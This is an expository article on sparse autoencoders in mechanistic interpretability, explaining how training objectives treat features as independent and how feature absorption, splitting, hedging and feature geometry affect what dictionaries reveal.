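# Relations Between Features in Sparse Dictionary Learning: Geometry, Co-activation and How They Are Measured

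## What a sparse dictionary is and what it reports

Sparse dictionary learning breaks the internal activity of a neural network into parts that a person can examine one at a time. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute their outputs. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) called it the field's most popular family of unsupervised methods for taking a network apart. An unsupervised method is not told in advance what to look for.

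Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied sparse coding to natural images in 1996, reconstructing each image patch from a few elements of a learned dictionary. Researchers began applying the approach to language models in earnest in 2023, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the activations of a larger one.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation. This list can have hundreds or thousands of entries and can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per entry.

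In language models, a single entry in the list of activations usually doesn't track one identifiable thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small one-layer model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Because of neurons like this, which are called polysemantic, researchers shifted their attention from single entries to directions, which are fixed combinations of many entries.

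### Features and directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network is thought to represent, such as "this text is French". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered counting any function of the input as a feature, but then a blend of "cat" and "car" would be as good a feature as "cat". Counting only properties that humans understand would exclude a chemical regularity that a protein model had discovered before chemists did. They settled loosely on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and conceded that this definition is slightly circular. In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues still listed the lack of a satisfying definition as an open problem.

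The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that features correspond to directions in the space of activations. Sharkey and colleagues add that when several concepts are present their vectors add, and that the intensity of a concept sets the length of its vector. So the activation for a French sentence that mentions a dog would be roughly a "French" vector plus a "dog" vector, each scaled by how strongly the property is present. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* gives the Matterhorn as an example of an input whose activation could lie far along the directions for "tallness", "pyramid" and "peak" at once, and more or less far along thousands of others.

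The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, which covers every feature, is false for some models. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, collect counterexamples, including days of the week and months of the year, which lie on circles in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. The weak version, which covers only some features, has plenty of support, though Lee and colleagues object that it is close to unfalsifiable.

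The answer also depends on how one defines the features. In a model trained on the board game Othello, a linear probe (a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries) distinguished black stones from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy. When the researchers labelled the stones "mine" and "yours" instead, accuracy rose to 99%. The representation was linear, but in terms the researchers had not thought to try at first.

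### More features than dimensions

A space with n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, so a layer with 512 neurons could represent only 512 features if each needed a direction perpendicular to all the others. But the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n, as Elhage and colleagues point out, and a network can use these if it tolerates some overlap. Representing more features than there are dimensions in this way is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, which means that an active feature also produces a weak reading along the directions that overlap with its own.

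*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a worked example with three features in a plane. Their directions are 120 degrees apart, with A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). Each feature is read by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction (multiplying matching entries and adding the products), then replacing any negative result with zero.

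| Active features | Activation | Dot products with A, B, C | Final readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at strength 2 | (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 |
| A at 2, B at 1 | (1.5, 0.87) | 1.5, 0, −1.5 | 1.5, 0, 0 |
| A, B and C at 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only A is active, the readings are correct, because the interference is negative and the last step removes it. When B is also active, A's reading is too low and B's is zero. A procedure that searched for the fewest non-negative strengths that add up to the activation would recover the correct values, 2 and 1. No procedure can recover the strengths when all three features are equally active, because the activation is then identical to the one for no features at all.

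So the scheme works when features are sparse, meaning rarely active, because they are then rarely active together. Elhage and colleagues gave small networks five features of unequal importance and two dimensions to store them in. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. These are toy models, and the researchers said it is very unclear how far the results carry over to real networks.

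### The sparse autoencoder

In the plane the three directions were given. In a trained language model nobody knows them, and the sparse autoencoder is an attempt to estimate them from a large sample of activations. It has two layers. The first, the encoder, turns an activation x into a long list of strengths z, most of them zero:

z = σ(W x + c)

Each row of the matrix W is the encoder direction of one latent, a learned unit of the dictionary. The encoder takes the dot product of x with that row and adds an offset from c. The function σ then sets the result to zero if it is too low, which in the simplest version, ReLU, means negative. The resulting values form the sparse code, which shows which latents are active on this token and how strongly.

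The second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the code:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ

Here b is a fixed offset and dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i, the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Decoder directions usually have length one, so zᵢ alone determines how much of that vector is added. A latent's encoder and decoder directions need not match. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which trained dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, starts them equal and lets them separate during training. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises activity in the code.

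The encoder is deliberately simple. Older dictionary-learning methods solve a new optimisation problem for each input, much like the cleverer procedure in the plane. Bricken and colleagues tried several of these methods and gave them up, partly because an autoencoder scales more easily to billions of activations. They also worried that a powerful solver might recover features that the model cannot use. A layer of a language model is about as simple as the encoder, so the model can plausibly use the features the encoder finds.

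A dictionary's width is the number of latents it contains. L0 measures its sparsity as the number of latents active on one input, usually given as an average. Bricken and colleagues decomposed 512 neurons into dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, training on 8 billion activations. The Gemma 3 dictionaries have about 16,000 to about a million latents, with L0 targets between 10 and 150. At a width of 16,000 and an L0 of 100, more than 99% of the latents are inactive on a typical token.

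Researchers choose a dictionary's width, the number of latents it has, before training, so the width doesn't estimate how many features the network has. Shi and colleagues cite a dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, in which roughly 12 million of the 34 million latents ever fire. They also repeat a warning from the team that built the original Gemma Scope dictionaries that many latents probably overlap, and that finding 30 million latents would not show that the model has 30 million features.

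If the hypothesis is right, a feature is part of the network, whereas a latent is part of the dictionary and must be tested to see whether it matches a feature. It is therefore useful to keep the two terms distinct, although many papers, including those by Bricken and colleagues, use "feature" for both.

### What the user receives

A finished dictionary normally appears as a list of latents, each with a number, a short text label, and the passages on which it fired most strongly. Google DeepMind directs users of its dictionaries to an interactive demo of this kind made by Neuronpedia. The browser that Bricken and colleagues published also showed which next tokens each latent makes more or less likely, and how the model's predictions change when the latent is switched off.

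Their best-documented entry is latent 3450, which fires on Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those where its activation is above 5. When active, the latent raises the model's predicted probability of Arabic characters coming next.

In a random sample, however, the latent did not fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article. Latent 3134, which is also specific to Arabic script, fired on those five. Some Arabic characters take up two tokens, and latent 3399 fires on the first while latent 3450 fires only on the last. The list has these three latents as separate entries. Bricken and colleagues found how the latents divide up Arabic script by checking which ones were active on the same snippet of text. They supplied tools for doing this, including a two-dimensional map of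 the whole dictionary, but the reader has to work out what it means for two latents to be neighbours.

We can ask whether a feature exists in the network, when it fires, and how it relates to other features. Bricken and colleagues had evidence that a feature for Arabic script exists, because they trained a second model from a different random start and its dictionary contained a latent whose activity correlated at 0.91 with that of latent 3450. They checked when latent 3450 fires by comparing it with an independent score for Arabic script across 40 million tokens, and found a correlation of 0.74. They had no comparable figure for how latents 3450, 3134 and 3399 relate to each other. Shi and colleagues' scale for grading evidence about features has a similar gap. Its six levels run from "some decoder can detect this feature" to a faithful account of the network's mechanism, and none is specifically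 about a relation between two features.

"Relation" can mean several things here, and they need separate measurements:

- The angle between two decoder directions, usually expressed as a cosine. It is 1 when the directions coincide, 0 at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. For any pair in the plane above it is −0.5.
- Joint firing, or co-activation. Two latents may be active on the same token, or within the same stretch of text, more or less often than their separate frequencies would lead one to expect.
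- Hierarchy, where one feature is a special case of another, as "Siamese cat" is of "cat".
- Membership of one continuous quantity. Monday and Tuesday are neighbouring points on a circle that represents the week, and several latents may each cover a piece of that circle.
- Causal effect. Turning one latent up or down in the running model may change how active another becomes, typically at a later layer.

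Knowing one of these is not enough to infer the rest. The three directions in the plane stay 120 degrees apart whether their features always occur together or never do. In feature absorption, a general latent fails to fire on an input because a more specific latent fires instead. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a latent for words beginning with "e" that does not fire on "elephant". Counts of joint firing would then show that the two latents rarely fire together, although one concept contains the other.

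Sharkey and colleagues object that sparse dictionary learning leaves the geometry of features unexplained. Splitting activations into single directions is reasonable only if a network's features are a "bag" with no internal structure, but their arrangement seems to reflect both what they mean and how the network uses them.

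## How the training objective treats features as separate

Training adjusts an SAE's encoder and decoder to make a single number, the loss, as small as possible. In the simplest version, the loss for one activation x with reconstruction x̂ is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the strengths of all the latents, and λ sets its weight relative to the reconstruction error. Strengths cannot be negative. Decoder vectors have length one, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty without changing the reconstruction by making the strengths tiny and the decoder vectors long.

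Each term in the penalty depends on only one latent. If two latents each fire on 1% of tokens, always at strength 1, together they add 0.02 to the average penalty per token. This total is the same whether they never fire on the same token, coincide by chance on one token in 10,000, or always fire together.

### Where independence comes in

The penalty also has a reading in terms of probability. Suppose each activation arose by drawing a strength for every latent, adding up the decoder vectors at those strengths, and adding Gaussian noise. The most probable code z for a given x is then the one that minimises

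−log p(x | z) − log p(z)

With Gaussian noise, the first term is the squared error, up to a scaling factor and a constant. In the second term, p(z) is the prior, the probability of a code before anyone looks at x. It reproduces the L1 penalty (with λ rescaled to match) if

p(z) ∝ exp(−λ Σᵢ zᵢ) = exp(−λz₁) · exp(−λz₂) · exp(−λz₃) · …

Each factor is a Laplace distribution restricted to non-negative values, and because the joint distribution is the product of these factors, the latents are independent. Under this prior, knowing that a "French" latent is active gives no information about whether a latent for accented letters is active too. To make the two more likely to be active together, the penalty would need a cross term such as −J z₁z₂ with J positive, which lowers the penalty when both are active.

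The Laplace shape describes real latents badly, because a draw from it is almost never exactly zero, whereas nearly all latents are zero on a typical token. Only the factorisation matters here, and it doesn't depend on that shape. An L0 penalty, which adds a fixed amount for each active latent, factorises in the same way.

TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty. They keep the k largest activations on each token and set the rest to zero. This makes latents dependent, since a latent that enters the top k pushes another out, but the rule is the same for every set of k latents. A hundred latents that fire together on every French sentence take up as many places in the top k as a hundred that have never fired together before.

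### Relations that survive training

None of this forces the learned latents to be statistically independent. The prior affects how training scores a code, but the data still determine which latents fire on which tokens. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained small SAEs on artificial data with two orthogonal features. The second feature fired with probability 0.2 when the first was active and 0.1 otherwise. An SAE with one latent for each feature learned both correctly, so its latents fired together more often than chance, as the features did. Such an SAE also learned both features correctly when the researchers swapped the two probabilities, which made the features anti-correlated.

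The reconstruction error does connect latents to one another. For two active latents, it contains the term 2 z₁z₂ (d₁ · d₂), so it depends on whether latents that fire together have overlapping decoder directions. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives that the best possible code subtracts from each latent's reading the part that other active latents with overlapping directions already account for. An ordinary SAE encoder has no such step, because it computes every reading from the activation alone. It matches the best code when the decoder directions are orthogonal, but generally falls short otherwise.

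A trained dictionary contains relations between features, although the training objective does not directly reward getting them right. When features occur together, a penalty with no cross terms can still change which latents the dictionary learns, so a researcher cannot simply train the dictionary first and measure the relations afterwards.

### Why merging is cheaper

Two orthogonal features, u and v, that each have length one and always fire together at strength 1 produce the activation u + v. A dictionary with a latent for each feature reconstructs this activation perfectly with two strengths of 1, so L1 = 2 and L0 = 2. A dictionary with one latent pointing along u + v also reconstructs it perfectly. That latent's direction must have length one, so it is (u + v)/√2 and its strength is √2, which gives L1 = √2 ≈ 1.41 and L0 = 1.

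The merged latent has a lower penalty by both measures. It is also a reasonable answer if the features never occur apart, since no amount of data could then show that there are two of them. The problem is that merging lowers the L1 penalty whenever the features' directions differ, because the strength of a merged latent equals the length of the summed vector, which is then less than the sum of the separate strengths. The reduction grows with the angle. Two features of strength 1 that are 120 degrees apart, like those in the plane in the previous section, sum to a vector of length 1, which halves the L1 penalty.

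The features u and v get separate latents because each sometimes fires alone. Suppose the data contain u alone, v alone, and both together, and the dictionary has room for two latents. If one latent is the merged direction and the other is u, they cannot reconstruct v alone, because that would require subtracting u, and strengths cannot be negative. Among the dictionaries that can reconstruct all three cases, the one with separate latents for u and v has the lowest sparsity penalty.

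This protection weakens when the dictionary has room for a third latent. The dictionary can keep u and v and add the merged direction for tokens where both occur, which lowers the penalty on those tokens from 2 to 1.41. Chanin and colleagues cite an example from Demian Till, in which an SAE learns a "red triangle" latent alongside "red" and "triangle". Dorrell extends the argument to any data point that activates two latents. If latents are plentiful, a single latent pointing at that data point represents it with a lower penalty, so one latent per data point is an optimal solution when width is unlimited.

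Fewer latents suffice when many data points lie along the same ray from the decoder's offset. Dorrell trained a 30-latent dictionary on points arranged in a cross, and only four latents became active, one for each arm. Language model activations presumably do not line up as neatly, and in practice the width the researcher chose limits merging.

### A general feature and a specific one

Many features never occur without a more general one, so they lack the examples that protected u and v. For instance, every token that is the word "short" also starts with S. If g is the general feature and s the specific one, the data contain g alone and g with s, but never s alone. The table gives the losses when g is active on 25% of tokens, s is active on 5%, both have strength 1, and their directions are orthogonal.

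| Tokens | Latents for g and s | Latents for g and for g + s |
|---|---|---|
| g alone (20%) | L1 = 1, L0 = 1 | L1 = 1, L0 = 1 |
| g and s (5%) | L1 = 2, L0 = 2 | L1 = 1.41, L0 = 1 |
| Average over all tokens | L1 = 0.30, L0 = 0.30 | L1 = 0.27, L0 = 0.25 |

Both dictionaries have two latents and reconstruct everything exactly. The second has a sparsity penalty that is 0.59 lower on each token where s occurs and the same on all other tokens, so its total penalty is lower however rare s is. But its first latent is no longer a detector for "starts with S", because it has to stay inactive on "short", where the other latent supplies the S direction as part of its own. This is how feature absorption, introduced earlier with "elephant", arises.

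The frequencies in the table come from Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), who trained an SAE on four artificial features in *A is for Absorption*. When all four fired independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When they let one fire only alongside another, the SAE learned the second dictionary in the table, but it still recovered the two features that fired independently.

Absorption hides that the two features fire together, and it also distorts the measured angle between them. The features are orthogonal, but the decoder directions of the two latents have a cosine similarity of 0.71.

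The same thing happens in a real model, Gemma 2 2B. In a dictionary with about 16,000 latents for layer 3, latent 6510 appears to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines the share of firings that are correct with the share of true cases caught, and 1 is perfect). It does not fire on "short", but latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, does. Latent 1085 has a cosine of only 0.12 with the S direction found by a linear probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510 fires on other words, so it contributes a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

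Chanin and colleagues then checked that the model uses this contribution. They asked it for the first letter of "short" and switched off one latent at a time. Latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the answer. After they removed the S direction from latent 1085, switching off the rest of it had no significant effect. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and changing the width or sparsity did not get rid of it. First letters are a convenient case because the correct answer is always known, and it is harder to say how often absorption affects concepts where it isn't.

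In feature splitting, a closely related effect, several narrow latents in a wider dictionary replace a broad one. Bricken and colleagues saw a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into latents for digits, letters and encoded ASCII text. In a dictionary for the first layer of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for an uppercase "L". They don't regard this as a defect in itself, since both latents are easy to recognise and the distinction may be useful.

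The penalty argument also explains splitting. If every dog in the data belongs to a listed breed, using one latent per breed, each including the "dog" direction, incurs a smaller penalty than using a "dog" latent plus a breed latent. If some dogs belong to no listed breed, a "dog" latent remains for them. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others". Neither splitting nor absorption is evidence that the network lacks a general concept of a dog. Some newer dictionaries change the penalty or the decoder to keep general latents intact.

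### When the dictionary is too narrow

Absorption requires a latent for each feature. When there are fewer latents than features, correlated features cause a different problem, which Chanin and colleagues call feature hedging. A latent that should represent one feature also represents part of another that has no latent of its own. Minimizing the reconstruction error causes hedging, and the sparsity penalty contributes little.

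In one of their cases, the dictionary has a single latent, with the same encoder and decoder direction and no offset. The general feature g fires alone on 30% of tokens and with the specific feature s on 10%. A latent pointing exactly along g leaves s unreconstructed on that 10%, so the average squared error is 0.10. Tilting the latent about 17 degrees towards s introduces a small error where g fires alone but removes more than half of the error where both fire, which lowers the average to 0.07. Squared error weights one large miss more heavily than several small ones, so the tilted latent has the lower loss even though it represents neither feature cleanly.

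The researchers trained one-latent SAEs on two orthogonal features related in four ways:

| Relation between the features | What the single latent learned |
|---|---|
| Independent | The first feature alone, correctly |
| The second fires only with the first | The first, plus about a quarter as much of the second |
| Positively correlated | A mixture under a weak L1 penalty, the first alone under a strong one |
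| Anti-correlated | The first, minus some of the second |

A stronger penalty helps only in the third case, where the tilt makes the latent fire on extra tokens. Even in the independent case, the missing feature shifted the decoder's fixed offset in the feature's direction by 0.2, the feature's average strength.

To look for hedging in a real model, Chanin and colleagues took trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, added 64 new latents, and continued training. If an old latent had been carrying part of a feature, its decoder direction should lose that part once the feature has its own latent. They measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones, subtracted the movement along random directions, and compared the result against the original SAE trained for equally long. The movement was much greater at widths of 4,096 and below than at larger widths, but had not reached zero at 65,536, the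 widest they tried.

A single latent added to one SAE came to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that changed most fired on "rel", the HTML attribute that such links use, which again fits the general-and-specific pattern. The measurement assumes that real SAEs behave like the toy models, in which absorption leaves the general latent's decoder unchanged and hedging alters it. In a real SAE, existing decoder directions might also move for other reasons as the dictionary adjusts to new latents.

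Changing the dictionary's width is therefore not a simple fix, because a narrow dictionary mixes correlated features within one latent and a wide one breaks up general features. Even very wide dictionaries seem to miss features, so Chanin and colleagues expect such mixing, or hedging, to be normal in language-model SAEs.

### Which features an optimal dictionary can keep apart

Full-width dictionaries in the experiments recovered the correlated features but not the nested ones, which suggests that statistical independence does not determine whether a dictionary can recover two features. Dorrell formalizes this as a condition that any optimal dictionary must meet under the L1 loss.

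The condition uses the tokens on which latent 1 is off. Each of these tokens has a value equal to latent 2's strength divided by its average over the whole dataset, minus 1. This value is −1 when latent 2 is off. It is large when latent 2 fires, because the average of a sparse latent is small. If θ is the angle between the two decoder directions, −cos θ must lie between the smallest and largest of these values. With more latents, the list of negative cosines must lie within the convex hull of the corresponding points, which is the smallest region without dents containing them all.

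For a latent that fires on 5% of tokens at strength 1, the average is 0.05, so the scaled value is −1 when it is off and 19 when it is on. If this latent is sometimes on and sometimes off while latent 1 is off, the range runs from −1 to 19, and any angle satisfies the condition. But if latent 1 is "dog" and the other latent is "labrador", which is always off when "dog" is off, the range shrinks to the single value −1. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, so the two latents would have to be identical. Strictly nested latents with different directions therefore cannot both belong to an optimal dictionary.

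Dorrell tested the two-latent version on three artificial datasets, varying the angle between the features. In the first, the features were sparse and independent. In the second, they were never off at the same time, which removes the lower end of the range and rules out closely aligned directions. In the third, they were strongly correlated but could still be off together. The trained latents mixed the two features noticeably only where the condition failed, and they kept the strongly correlated features separate.

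The property that protects features is therefore closer to range-independence, meaning that switching one feature off leaves the others free to take their full range of values. Two features can be strongly correlated and still have this property. A single token with "labrador" active and "dog" off can satisfy the pairwise condition.

Dorrell also checked a published SAE with 24,576 latents for GPT-2 small. On the kind of web text used to train it, none of about 14 million ordered pairs among its more active latents broke the condition. The test is lenient, because a single token can satisfy it, so this result is modest support for the theory. The test can fail, though, and violations did appear on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, one latent that responds to French words inside English text fired so widely on French Wikipedia that it was active every time a certain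 grammatical latent was. A researcher who searches firing counts on ordinary web text for a latent that fires only when another does should therefore expect to find none, whatever hierarchies the model has.

A companion condition covers features missing from the dictionary and reproduces hedging. If "labrador" has no latent, the "dog" latent must tilt towards the "labrador" direction, even if the two features' directions are orthogonal in the model. Dorrell's analysis also explains the pairs of opposite latents that other researchers had found in SAEs for Gemma 2. When a quantity is active more than half the time, the training loss is lowest if two opposite latents share it. These latents have a cosine of −1 because the SAE doesn't allow negative activations, and such pairs disappear in SAEs that do.

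The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary can satisfy them and still be wrong. They also describe an ideal solver and leave out the limits of a real encoder.

Proofs that an SAE recovers the true features need stronger assumptions. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, analyse features that are almost always off. They split the loss according to how many features are active at once and keep only the part with one active feature. The loss then becomes a sum of separate reconstruction problems, one per feature, and joint firing drops out of the mathematics. (They use "feature absorption" for a single latent that responds to several features, which is a different fault from the one above.)

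That simplification seems doubtful for language models because it requires tokens with two or more active features to be rare, and SAEs typically use many latents on each token. It also fails for features that always fire together, however rare they are, because they occur together as often as each occurs at all.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, model each activation as a non-negative mixture of a few features and note that the same data can have more than one such decomposition. Their training method adjusts each latent's offset to control how often the latent fires, and they prove that it recovers all the features when the data follow their model and meet certain other conditions. They illustrate the model with a sentence in which a muddy footprint and a broken window together lead to the word "burglary". Full recovery would return the footprint and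 the window as two separate directions, but the dictionary would still not show that they jointly point to a burglary.

### The shape each encoder assumes

In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue that the encoder adds assumptions to those in the loss. They write an SAE as two nested optimisation problems. The outer problem minimises reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty. The inner problem restricts which codes are available. The encoder computes its readings Wx + c and then maps them to the nearest point in a fixed set of allowed codes. For ReLU, this set contains all codes without negative entries, and TopK further limits it to codes with at most k non-zero entries.

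The allowed set determines the region of activation space in which a latent fires. A ReLU latent fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary, regardless of the other latents' boundaries, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. JumpReLU, a variant with a threshold for each latent, has the same limitation. In TopK, only the k largest latents fire, so each latent's region depends on the others. These regions are defined by angle and are more flexible, but fixing k amounts to assuming that every concept needs the same number of latents.

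Hindupur and colleagues tested both weaknesses on clusters of points, with each cluster standing for a concept. In two dimensions, they placed some clusters close to the origin, where no straight line could separate them from the rest. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had latents with a perfect F1 score on a cluster that a line could separate, but none scored above 0.5 on one that a line couldn't. TopK did somewhat poorly on both. In a second test, five clusters in a 128-dimensional space varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension, while ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for clusters that varied along more dimensions.

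They then built SpaDE, an encoder without these two limits. Each latent has a prototype, a point in activation space, and the encoder measures the squared distance from the activation to every prototype. It converts these distances into non-negative strengths that sum to one, most of them exactly zero. The latents with the nearest prototypes get the non-zero strengths, and their number can vary from input to input. SpaDE isolated both test clusters perfectly in the two-dimensional experiment. It also had the most specific latents on activations from the image model DINOv2, and some of them matched a single class of image, such as French horns, without error.

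These tests show convincingly that the choice of encoder affects which concepts an SAE can find. They don't show how the encoders handle related features, because Hindupur and colleagues used only mutually exclusive concepts, as they acknowledge. In that setting, latents that fire across several concepts are a sign of failure, and the researchers treat them that way. But for a French sentence about a dog, two latents should fire together. SpaDE is not well suited to that case because its latent strengths must sum to one, so the code cannot represent both features becoming stronger at once.

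## What the arrangement of features adds, and where it comes from

The directions in a trained dictionary have an arrangement, even though the training objective ignores most relations between them. This arrangement might be a by-product of fitting many features into a small space, in which case a list of features and their firing patterns would describe a layer well enough. Alternatively, the positions might carry information of their own, as Jake Mendel argued in 2024 in Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*.

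### The copying test

Mendel's argument starts from a standard for understanding. Someone who fully understands the activations at one layer should be able to explain them to another person in terms that both of them grasp. The other person should then be able to build a space of activations that works equally well, though it need not be identical. An SAE user who tried to meet this standard would hand over three things:

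1. A list of the features, perhaps 100 million of them, each with a short description in words.
2. The rule that the activation on any input is a weighted sum of the directions of the features present.
3. Advice on where to put the directions, which is that any large set of nearly perpendicular ones will do.

Mendel supposes that the SAE reconstructs every activation perfectly and that the descriptions predict exactly when each feature fires, which is more than current dictionaries can achieve. He claims that a copy of the activations with the feature directions placed at random would still contain less relevant information than the original, and that a model could make less use of it.

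A fair version of this thought experiment would retrain the model's later layers on the copied space. Those layers have learned to read features from their old positions, so moving the directions without retraining would break the model. Even rotating the whole arrangement would break it, although a rotation preserves every angle.

Mendel argues that the rules don't allow the user to hand over the decoder matrix, which lists every direction, because nobody understands what information the matrix contains. The network's own weights would also let someone rebuild the space, but they don't explain it either.

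A better reply is to supply the correlations between features and choose the rest of the arrangement at random. Mendel mentions this option but is unsure whether a huge table of correlations counts as something a person understands. If the table holds the cosines between feature directions, it fixes the whole arrangement except for rotation and reflection, so supplying it amounts to supplying the geometry. If it holds how often features occur together in text, whether the arrangement follows from it is an empirical question. If the arrangement does follow, the geometry only repeats statistics that anyone could collect without looking at the directions. This possibility seems to be the strongest objection to Mendel's argument.

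### Mendel's evidence

His main example is the circles formed by the days of the week and the months. Their calendar order needs explaining, whereas it would be unsurprising for related features just to have similar directions or share a subspace.

Mendel also suspects that structure like these circles is typical. A circle is easy to see in a plot because it fits in two dimensions, and researchers knew to look for one because they had already seen a small network do modular addition with circles. More complicated shapes could be common without anyone having noticed. This is a good reason not to infer from the shortage of known examples that structure is rare, but it doesn't show that structure is common. The team that found the circles inspected about 2,000 clusters of latents in Mistral 7B and judged only the days and the months clearly interesting.

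Two further pieces of evidence that the arrangement of features matters come from the dictionary as a whole. UMAP draws high-dimensional points on a flat map while trying to keep near neighbours together, and UMAP maps of the decoder directions have structure that a person can explore for hours. If the feature list contained everything important, these maps should look random. Feature splitting also suggests that a latent's position depends on its meaning, and hints at a complicated hierarchy.

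Both are weaker than they look, because the SAE's sparsity penalty can produce the same patterns. The dog-breed latents in the previous section all include the "dog" direction, so any two of them have a cosine of about 0.5 and would cluster on the map, even if the model's own directions for "dog" and for every breed are all perpendicular. The order of the months is harder to explain this way, since a shared direction would bring the twelve latents together without putting them in order.

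### What a theory of arrangement might look like

Mendel considers three ways this could turn out. In the pessimistic one, each circle, tetrahedron or dense region needs its own explanation, and researchers can at best catalogue the common types. He finds this plausible but thinks it is much too early to settle for it.

Alternatively, someone might find a general theory that supplements superposition. Researchers would first describe the dictionary, then use the theory to describe where its features are. The nearest existing idea, proposed by researchers at Anthropic, is to arrange features in a tree by comparing dictionaries of different widths. Each broad latent is the parent of the narrower ones that replace it. Mendel doubts that a tree is enough, because it is hard to see how a tree could account for features arranged in a circle.

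Mendel also puts "quite substantial probability" on a theory that replaces superposition. To show how SAEs could work well in a space organised on some other principle, he imagines giving every sentence on the internet a position, so that the distance between two sentences matches their difference in meaning. A sentence about blue boats would be close to sentences about other blue things and about other boats. A clustering method would find clusters for "blue" and "boat", but these would be a consequence of how the space is organised, not its building blocks. If training an SAE is like clustering, good latents might arise in the same way. He concedes that this gets less plausible as SAEs improve, because any rival theory has to explain their success too.

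How serious the problem is depends on how many relations matter. Sharkey and colleagues, who object to treating features as an unstructured "bag", distinguish between local relations and all-to-all relations. If understanding a network requires knowing the position of every feature relative to every other, they think current approaches might have a fundamental problem. A dictionary with a million latents has about 500 billion pairs. If only relations among small groups of features matter, the bag may be a workable starting point, and researchers could add notes to it, for instance that seven particular latents form a circle. Sharkey and colleagues don't say which is the case.

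### Where random placement would work

The third item on the SAE user's list comes from toy models of superposition. Elhage and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to compress a list of feature values into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them all. The network stands in for the model that an SAE would be used to study. Unlike an SAE, it has a middle layer narrower than its input. Because the researchers generated the features themselves, they could read every feature's direction from the trained weights.

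When the features are sparse and independent, overlap between directions is only a source of noise, so training tends to spread the directions apart. Shi and colleagues list the resulting shapes as opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons, tetrahedra and square antiprisms (roughly, a cube whose top has been twisted by 45 degrees). Several shapes can exist side by side in perpendicular subspaces. The fraction of a dimension that each feature occupies is

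Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

where wᵢ is the feature's direction and ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length one. A feature that is perpendicular to all the others gets a value of 1. The value is 1/2 in an opposite pair, 2/3 in a triangle, 3/4 in a tetrahedron and 2/5 in a pentagon. In each case this is the number of dimensions divided by the number of features, so the features share the space equally.

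Mendel's copy would work well for five independent features, equally sparse and equally important, arranged in a pentagon. Ignoring rotations and reflections, there are 12 ways to order them around the pentagon, and all 12 have the same reconstruction error because the features are statistically interchangeable. Someone who knew only that the shape was a pentagon could assign the features to its corners at random without increasing the error.

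Correlations remove this freedom. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small networks from different random starts to decide which class had the most evidence in the input. There were more classes than dimensions, for example seven classes in a plane. The researchers compared the cosines between class directions across 45 pairs of networks under each of three conditions:

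| Correlation in the input | Arrangement across networks |
|---|---|
| None | Varies widely |
| Inputs for one class come on together with inputs for a partner class | Partners at right angles, the rest free |
| Classes form a ring, and neighbours tend to be active together | Nearly identical, up to rotation |

In the first row, the arrangement differs from one random start to the next, as we would expect if it were an accident of training. With strong correlations it hardly differs, so in these networks the data largely determine the geometry.

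### When interference helps

In the networks of Stevinson and colleagues, partner classes settled at right angles, which fits the usual view that features should avoid interfering with one another. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, argue that for many correlated features the opposite happens. They use the same kind of compressing network as the 2022 toy models and write its reading of feature i as

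f̂ᵢ = ReLU( ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ )

Here fᵢ is the true value of the feature and bᵢ is an offset. The first term is the signal from the feature itself, and the sum is the interference from all the other features.

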